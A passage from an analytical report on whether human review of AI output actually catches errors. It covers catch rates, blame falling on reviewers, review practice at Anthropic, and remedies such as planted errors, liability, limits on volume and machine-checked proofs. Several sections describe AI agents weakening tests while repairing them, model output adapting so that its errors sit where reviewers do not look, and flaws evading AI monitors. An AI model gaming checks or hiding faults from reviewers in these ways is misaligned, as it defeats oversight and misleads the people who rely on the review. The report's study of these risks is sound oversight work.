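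A deployer could also treat the rule as paperwork. The International Association of Privacy Professionals' *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Such a chart can identify the reviewer, but it doesn't show whether she has time to check the AI's output.

### The same record with four times the errors

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 of them (2%) wrong. Reviewers let 40 of those errors through if they catch 80% of them, and 160 if they catch 20%. In both cases, every decision is recorded as reviewed by a person. A catch rate of 20% is plausible for some tasks, since the inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were right only about 20% of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

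Counting overrides would not show which group is better. If reviewers override only wrong decisions, the weaker group overrides 40, or 0.4% of the total. Good reviewers working with a better AI would also override 40 if the AI were wrong 0.5% of the time and they caught 80% of its errors.

An audit could tell the two groups of reviewers apart. If experts re-examined 500 randomly chosen approved decisions, they would expect to find about two errors from the better group and eight from the weaker one. A regulator who asks only whether a human reviewed the decisions will not learn about this difference.

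### Critics and defenders of oversight rules

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies. He argues that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people often cannot. The promise of oversight then makes a flawed system look acceptable and gives agencies and vendors a way to avoid responsibility for it.

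The calculation above shows how this could happen. Suppose staff who work without AI get 1% of the 10,000 decisions wrong, or 100. If an agency adopts the AI and its reviewers catch 80% of the AI's errors, the number of wrong decisions falls to 40. If they catch 20%, it rises to 160. An agency that assumes the 80% rate without measuring it could adopt a system that makes its decisions worse and cite its reviewers as the reason the system is safe.

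Green also told the Financial Times that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, according to Hindi (2025) in *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* He proposes instead that agencies justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that their form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence before the agency could adopt the system.

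The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a related problem, which she called the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the person closest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and the organisations behind it. The loan officer with time for six overrides could end up in this position, because if the AI wrongly refuses a seventh applicant, the bank can show that she approved the decision.

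Her criticism also complicates the case for tracing errors to individuals. Burke could open the cited cases and chooses not to, so tracing errors to him gives him a reason to check. But the bank has not given the loan officer enough time to check, so she would have a reason to leave or to work unpaid hours. Some courts may already consider such differences, since the Delaware judge did not fine the local lawyer who said he had received his brief at the last minute.

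Defenders of human review can fairly reply that even reviewers who catch only 20% of errors spare 40 people a wrong decision, and that abolishing the review would not make the AI more accurate. A quick review can also catch more errors per hour than a thorough one. If catching 20% of the errors takes one minute per decision and catching 80% takes six, the quick review takes about four hours of work for each error caught, and the thorough one takes just over six.

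A named reviewer also gives an applicant someone who must answer questions about a decision. Article 26 makes it harder for a bank to put all the blame on the reviewer, because the bank has its own duty to support her, and a regulator can ask whether it did. Finally, an audit can measure the errors that reviewers miss, so an organisation can find out whether its oversight works and improve it.

This reply depends on reviewers rarely overruling the AI when it is right. If they wrongly override 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, they add 98 errors. The better group then leaves 138 errors and the weaker group 258, compared with 200 without any review. An organisation therefore has to measure both missed errors and wrong overrides before it can conclude that some review is better than none.

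Green's criticism is strongest where nobody has made these measurements. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says too many people treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a human is looking over it.

### When a whole profession misses the same error

A lapse in checking does more damage if reviewers everywhere share it. Suppose 50 banks use the same AI, which misreads the income of self-employed applicants, and each bank's reviewers have a 10% chance of noticing the fault in a given month. If those chances are independent, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one bank notices that month and can warn the others. If reviewers at all the banks skip the same check under the same deadlines, so that either all of them notice or none do, the chance falls to 10%, even though each bank's reviewers are as likely to notice as before.

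Competition can make firms more likely to miss the same AI errors, because firms that compete on speed have a reason to cut the same slow checks. If one bank wrongly refuses an applicant, the applicant can usually try another, but this does not help if the next bank uses the same AI and its reviewers accept the same mistake.

Lapses are also harder to recognise when they are shared. An auditor who compares banks will notice if one lets through four times as many errors as its rivals, but if all the banks have the same high error rate, that rate will look normal.

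The evidence on how often this happens is indirect. In the simulation with AI-drafted replies to patients, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, so a second doctor would often have missed it too. But most experiments measure how many errors people miss, not whether people at competing firms miss the same ones.

### Review inside an AI company

AI companies also rely on review while competing on speed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals unless AI sped up its own development.

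Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. JRJ (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reports these figures from Anthropic's securities filing.

Engineers cannot read that much code as closely as they once could. Suppose they had just enough time to check everything in 2024. They could now check about 2% of the code in the same time, and about 11% in five times as long. By Gan's formula, machines would have to do roughly 90% of the checking for 90% of the code to be checked at all.

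The same problem affects staff who don't write code. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that reading everything their AI agents produced would take non-technical employees half their working week. By August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Employees responded by monitoring the agents' work and building tools that make it easier to see.

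Anthropic has also automated much of its code checking, so none of this shows that it checks its code badly. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) reports that review had become a bottleneck after code output per engineer tripled in a year. The company now has a team of AI agents look for bugs in nearly every pull request. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25 on average. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%.

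Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the agents' findings as incorrect. In one case, the agents flagged a one-line change that would have stopped a service from authenticating users. The engineer said they would not have caught it themselves. These results suggest that the tool finds real bugs and raises few false alarms, but they do not show how many it misses, and Anthropic, which sells the tool, has a commercial interest in it.

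In March, Anthropic described approval as "still a human call". By July, the team behind Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had stopped using human reviewers for some changes. Cat Wu, a member of the team, explained the process in an interview, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). People reviewed everything at first. Over more than six months, the team identified files for which the automated reviewer was catching "100% of the issues" and stopped requiring human review for those files. When a change causes an incident, the team adds that change to a set of tests for the automated reviewer.

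This is closer to the Swedish breast-screening trial than to Burke's skimming, because the team decided where people could stop reading instead of leaving it to each engineer. But the 100% can only include issues that somebody found, and Wu gave no count of missed bugs to compare with the trial's count of missed cancers.

Critical changes still need approval from a code owner, a named engineer responsible for that part of the product. This makes errors easier to trace. But code owners may not understand how their part affects everything else. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of its code in mind.

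Yang Liang (2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that Claude writes all the code for Anthropic's platform engineering team, while the engineers design systems and verify the results. Agents there can already repair tests on their own. If an agent weakens a test while repairing it, faulty code could later pass.

There is less information about how Anthropic rewards this work. Fiona Fung, an engineering director, writes in Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) that she now gives less weight to "raw throughput" when building her team, because the models supply it. She looks for product sense and deep technical expertise instead. Wilmers and colleagues also found that hiring managers increasingly emphasised autonomy and judgement. Both accounts are some evidence against the claim that employers reward volume, although a person with good judgement may still skip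 checks.

Fung recommends that engineering leaders track how quickly new staff become effective, how long pull requests take and how many code changes involve Claude. She warns them not to mistake throughput for success, but none of these three numbers measures errors. A reviewer who delayed a pull request for a day to find a serious bug would make the pull request time worse.

According to Yang Liang, junior employees' share of Anthropic's technical staff fell from 21% to 14% between early 2025 and 2026, and their share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Experienced engineers may catch more errors, as experienced radiologists did. But if companies hire few juniors, fewer people will gain the experience that future reviewers will need.

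None of these accounts states how much time a code owner has for each change or whether finding a serious bug helps an engineer's career, so they don't show whether careful reviewers get ahead at Anthropic.

### Output that has adapted to its reviewers

A reviewer who closely reads half of each document will catch about half of the ordinary mistakes, if they are spread evenly and she recognises the ones she reads. She will catch fewer if the AI's output has adapted to what reviewers look for.

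This can happen without intent to deceive. If developers train a model on reviewers' approval, or keep whichever version people accept most often, the faults reviewers notice become rarer and the ones they overlook remain. Each version then looks better than the last, partly because it is better and partly because its remaining errors are in the parts nobody reads. In the extreme case, the same reviewer working just as hard would catch none of them.

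An employer who tested her with ordinary mistakes would then overestimate how well she protects against this kind of output. Tests built from past incidents have a similar gap, because they leave out errors that caused no visible incident. Automated review may not close the gap either, because a reviewing model that resembles the one that wrote the code may miss the same errors. Giving people more time to repeat the same checks would also do little, because the remaining errors are the ones those checks miss.

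## Ways to make checking pay

An employer who wants Burke to open the cases he cites could pay him to check, trace more of his mistakes to him, give him more time, promote colleagues who find errors, or buy software that makes each check quicker. These measures work in different ways, so one that works on a careless lawyer may have no effect on an overloaded one.

### Paying for checks

Paying workers for correct results loses its effect as AI improves, but an employer who can observe checking can pay for it directly. Huang and colleagues add a reward of 0.2 × *s* to their model, where *s* is the worker's checking effort. More workers then check the AI's output, and fewer make the institution worse off than it was without AI. For a worker with an efficiency of 0.6, the reliability at which checking becomes worthwhile falls from 0.17 to about 0.13.

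Burke's reliability is only 0.1, so this reward would not change what he does. A reward of 0.5 × *s* would lead him to check with an effort of about 0.45, but he would catch only 8% of the AI's errors. His firm would get about 5.1 after paying him, compared with 4.9 if he checked nothing and 6.9 if he worked by hand. Training may therefore have to come first. Huang and colleagues find that if better checking and faster manual work cost the same to teach, teaching better checking is usually the cheaper way to bring a worker up to the institution's standard.

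The employer in the model sees effort exactly, but a real law firm sees only traces of it, such as which cases a lawyer opened and for how long. Burke could leave 27 cases open on his screen without reading them. The result of a check is harder to fake. The firm could pay lawyers to note, beside each citation, the page and sentence that support the argument. If Burke invented 13 of 27 notes and a partner looked up three at random, the partner would have an 88% chance of finding at least one false note.

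Writing the notes takes time, so they suit court filings better than internal memos. Burke could also ask an AI tool to write them. The partner would still catch false notes, but accurate ones would no longer be evidence that Burke had read the cases.

### Planted errors in airports and laboratories

Airports have the most experience with planted errors. Software adds an image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener presses a button if they suspect a threat. The system then reveals whether the threat was planted. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years (*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, 2025).

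The scores predicted performance on real objects. When testers tried to smuggle prohibited items through security, a screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% better odds of finding them. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted images. An employer can therefore use such scores to compare people, but using them to estimate how many real errors people catch would give too high a number.

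Judging one person fairly takes many tests. Screeners had to see an average of about 125 planted images each in half a year before 70% of the variation in their scores reflected real differences between them. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 80% if the scores have consequences for individuals, and reaching that level took 214 images. A lawyer who files 15 briefs a month, 3% of them with a planted error, would need about 40 years to see 214 errors. Planting errors in 3% of citations instead, at 27 citations per brief, would cut this to about a year and a half, but more than half of the briefs would then contain a planted error. Most firms could use planted errors to compare teams or methods long before they could use them fairly to decide who makes partner.

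Planted errors may also help people find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for rare letters on a screen. In an experiment with 32 students, planted letters raised the share of other rare letters they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no clear increase in false alarms. In another experiment, all the planted letters were of one kind, and participants became no better at finding the other kind. If the same is true of legal drafts, planting only invented cases may not help a firm's lawyers notice real cases that the AI has misdescribed.

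Realistic tests take work to prepare. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a Houston crime laboratory tested its own analysts. Staff invented suspects and addresses, prepared evidence and sent it through the police property room. Some volunteers had their fingerprints entered in a local database under false names. The laboratory submitted 973 of these test cases between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests.

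Planted material can have small flaws without ruining a test. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found that about one planted image in six looked artificial because the threat lay at an odd angle to other items. They estimated that screeners would miss 12.8% of the images without this flaw, compared with 11.7% with it.

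The difficulty of the errors matters too. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in scientific papers. The AI models found the first set too easily for the test to be useful. Making harder errors required deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how the main measure was calculated. A law firm could similarly remove an important precedent from a draft to test whether reviewers notice omissions, which looking up citations cannot reveal.

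The firm should also include drafts without errors, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by flagging everything. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses a clean copy of each paper to count false alarms, and spreads the planted errors over three other copies so that no copy has unusually many.

Managers can undermine a test by controlling its results. Grover told the US Senate in *Aviation Security* (2016) that some airports had not reported required data on how well screeners identified prohibited items. An independent contractor's tests also indicated that official pass rates in covert tests were probably too high. The Houston laboratory reduced this risk by giving the testing to a quality division that reports directly to senior management.

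Staff may resent a test they discover by accident, but a firm can announce that it plants errors without revealing which drafts contain them. The screeners at the European airport knew about the planted images. Yin and colleagues call for transparent policies and fair wages wherever employers use such a scheme, but they tested their own only on simulated workers, so its effect on real data labellers' trust is unknown.

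AI companies could test their whole review process by planting flaws. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that they report what share of planted flaws gets past both AI monitors and human reviewers. It also proposes reporting the time from an AI agent's action to the first warning, from the warning to a human review, and from the review to a fix. Less than 0.01% of the agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety reviewers, so a test of those reviewers alone would miss any flaw that the monitors never sent them.

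### Tracing errors and deciding who pays

A named sign-off identifies the person responsible for an error, but gives that person little reason to check unless somebody later looks for errors. Florida's courts now require a verification of this kind, according to UNC Law Library. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies take a sample of AI-written work and record whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects the work contained and when someone found them. This would help because a manager could then distinguish errors that a reviewer missed from errors in work nobody reviewed.

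The paper rates the feasibility of this as only low to moderate, partly because people and AI often write different parts of the same work. Staff may also hide mistakes if a reported mistake can prevent them from being promoted. Leniency towards people who report their own errors would help, though it has the same drawback as courts' leniency towards lawyers who apologise.

Medical laboratories trace errors by re-reading old work. *Informatics applied to cytology* describes how cervical screening laboratories, as standard practice, re-examine 10% of the smears that a screener has called negative, or those from high-risk patients, and can compare the results for each screener. The error rate they find can depend heavily on which slides they choose and who re-reads them. *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening* cites a pooled analysis in which reviewers reclassified 340 of 655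 supposedly normal slides as abnormal, but other studies found misreadings in only 4.6% to 15%.

Hindsight can make an error look easier to catch than it was. Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023) tried to avoid this in a Polish audit, *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*. They re-examined slides that laboratories had reported as negative before the women were diagnosed with cancer. Each slide was mixed with two others, and three experienced pathologists read the whole set independently. A result counted only if at least two of them agreed.

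An employer could adapt this method to decide whether a missed error was the reviewer's fault or due to the pace it had set. Suppose a loan officer has time to override only six of the AI's decisions a day, and she approves a seventh wrong refusal. The bank could mix that file with two sound ones and give them to several colleagues, some working to her deadline and others with as much time as they wanted. If most colleagues caught the error even under the deadline, she may have been careless or need training. If they caught it only with more time, the bank should pay for the error, because only the bank can change the pace. If they missed it either way, the bank needs a different safeguard.

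Liability can give a firm a reason to check even when nobody can observe the checks. In the earlier example, a $300 check prevented $700 of losses, but the firm skipped it because it would bear only $200 of them. A rule that made the firm bear more than $300 of the losses would reverse that decision. The firm could still pass its losses on to a junior by deducting them from her pay, so the rule should limit such deductions when the firm controls the workload.

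Insurance can weaken this incentive, since an insured firm no longer bears the whole loss. Insurers can also strengthen the incentive by charging less to firms whose staff do well in tests with planted errors. A written policy would be poor evidence of careful checking, because firms such as KPMG had rules about verifying sources and still published false ones. No study appears to have tested whether insurance premiums change how carefully people check AI output.

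### Protecting reviewers' time

People get worse at spotting rare problems as they tire. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research centre, cites airport data in which screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied usually changed tasks about every 20 minutes. A law firm could similarly review a long brief in short sessions, though switching between tasks would take some time.

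Extra time helps only if people use it to look more closely. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which making people wait before they answered did not eliminate their tendency to miss rare targets. In another, tracking people's eyes and showing them which parts of the screen they had not looked at did not help either.

Limiting how much work enters review keeps the queue from growing. Some work still has to wait, but the author now bears the delay and so has a reason to send only changes worth reviewing. Developers can get around a limit on the number of pull requests by making each one larger. A limit on size prevents this and makes changes easier to follow, but developers may then split one change into pieces that make sense only together.

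Second readers are expensive, and each reader may rely on the other to catch errors, as reviewers at different levels of an accounting firm can. If one reader alone catches 60% of errors but each member of a pair catches only 36%, the pair together catches 59%. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second reader reduced misses of rare targets and another in which a second reader did not. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a legal case in which neither the filing lawyer nor the trial court caught invented citations, and the court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later overturned. An employer can reduce the cost by using second readers only for risky work, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did.

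### Hiring and promoting people who find errors

Employers learn less about a job candidate from polished work now that AI can produce it. Qiu and colleagues report that Google is piloting interviews in which candidates use an AI assistant to fix a faulty program, and interviewers judge how well they direct the assistant and check its answers. A law firm could give applicants an AI-written brief with planted errors and ask them to find the errors.

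One short test would often pick the wrong person. Suppose one candidate catches 70% of planted errors on average and another catches 40%. On a test with five errors, the weaker candidate has about a 25% chance of matching or beating the stronger one. With 20 errors, the chance falls to about 3%. A longer test takes more of the firm's and applicants' time, and some applicants will practise for it.

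An interview measures how well people check when someone is watching. Burke might find every false citation in the interview and open none of the cases once he had the job. Promotion is a better opportunity to reward care because the firm can use records from ordinary work, such as errors found in random audits or faults a lawyer caught in colleagues' drafts. Partners would have to give these records real weight, as well as the number of briefs a lawyer writes. They should also adjust for difficulty, or lawyers will compete to review the worst drafts.

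### Making each check cheaper

An automated citation checker could confirm in seconds that most of the cases in a brief exist, but Adams would still have to read the passages, which takes longer. Lawyers may be tempted to skip that reading when the checker finds no problems. Tools that retrieve real sources can also make things up. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools, although newer tools may do better.

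Code-review agents have a mixed record. Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, compared agent-written pull requests according to who had commented on them:

| Reviewers | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| People only | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

The researchers then examined the 98 requests that had only AI reviewers and were closed without merging. In 60.2% of them, no more than 30% of the comments mentioned a serious or important problem, judging by keywords. They conclude that useless comments contributed to the failures, but they did not measure comments on merged requests in the same way, so those requests might have had just as many useless comments. Developers may also have ignored some requests from the start, leaving only AI reviewers to comment.

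A good reviewer should stop bad code, so a low merge rate does not mean that AI reviewers miss errors. The more direct problem is the time people spend on useless comments. Chowdhury and Ferdous recommend using AI reviewers for narrow checks, such as security, and requiring a person to approve each change. Anthropic later reported that fewer than 1% of its own review tool's findings were marked as incorrect, which suggests that false alarms can be much less common.

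Machine-checked proofs offer stronger protection against some errors. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, so nobody has to read or trust the AI's reasoning. Such proofs used to take far too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, an operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. AI can now write many proofs itself, which reduces the work needed.

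### When the checker is also AI

A person still has to decide which property of the software to prove. A payroll program could be proved never to crash and still pay everyone twice. The reviewer no longer has to read thousands of lines of code, but does have to check carefully whether the property covers what users need. A developer under pressure could choose a property that is easy to prove and advertise the software as proved.

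AI reviewers that give opinions instead of proofs may share the mistakes of the AI that wrote the work. Suppose an AI draft contains 100 errors, and a second AI would catch 90% of them, leaving ten, if the two models' weaknesses were unrelated. If 40 of the errors come from a misunderstanding that both models share, the second AI catches 54 of the other 60 and leaves 46. Running it again could remove at most six more. Chowdhury and Ferdous note that agents often review code written by an AI from the same provider, where shared mistakes are a particular concern. Using a different provider may help, but only a test with real past errors can show how much.

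*Flow-by-Flow* points out that somebody must also check whether the AI reviewer is right. The output alone may not contain enough information to tell. For example, a summary can contain only true statements and still reverse the meaning of its source by leaving something out. For AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing the output does not reliably catch errors and that people need to supervise the agent while it works. Supervision takes more human time, so it is most practical for actions that would be hard to undo.

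### Matching the measure to the problem

Repeated tests with planted errors can help an employer distinguish between selection, adaptation and overload. Each person's results should hold steady under selection and get worse under adaptation. Under overload, reviewers should still catch errors in what they manage to read.

| Process | Measures most likely to help | Measures likely to disappoint |
|---|---|---|
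| Selection | Promotion based on errors found and missed; liability that stops careless firms undercutting careful ones | Training for people whom the firm will not promote |
| Adaptation | Rewards for evidence of checks; planted errors; practice without AI where skills have declined | Hiring more careful people and then rewarding them for volume |
| Overload | Limits on volume; more reviewers; automated checks; proofs | Penalties for individuals who have no time to check |

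Some measures make another problem worse. Planting errors in 3% of drafts adds about 3% to reviewers' work, which may be too much for an overloaded team. Automation can relieve that team, but if managers respond by doubling the number of drafts, the reviewers will soon be as far behind as before.
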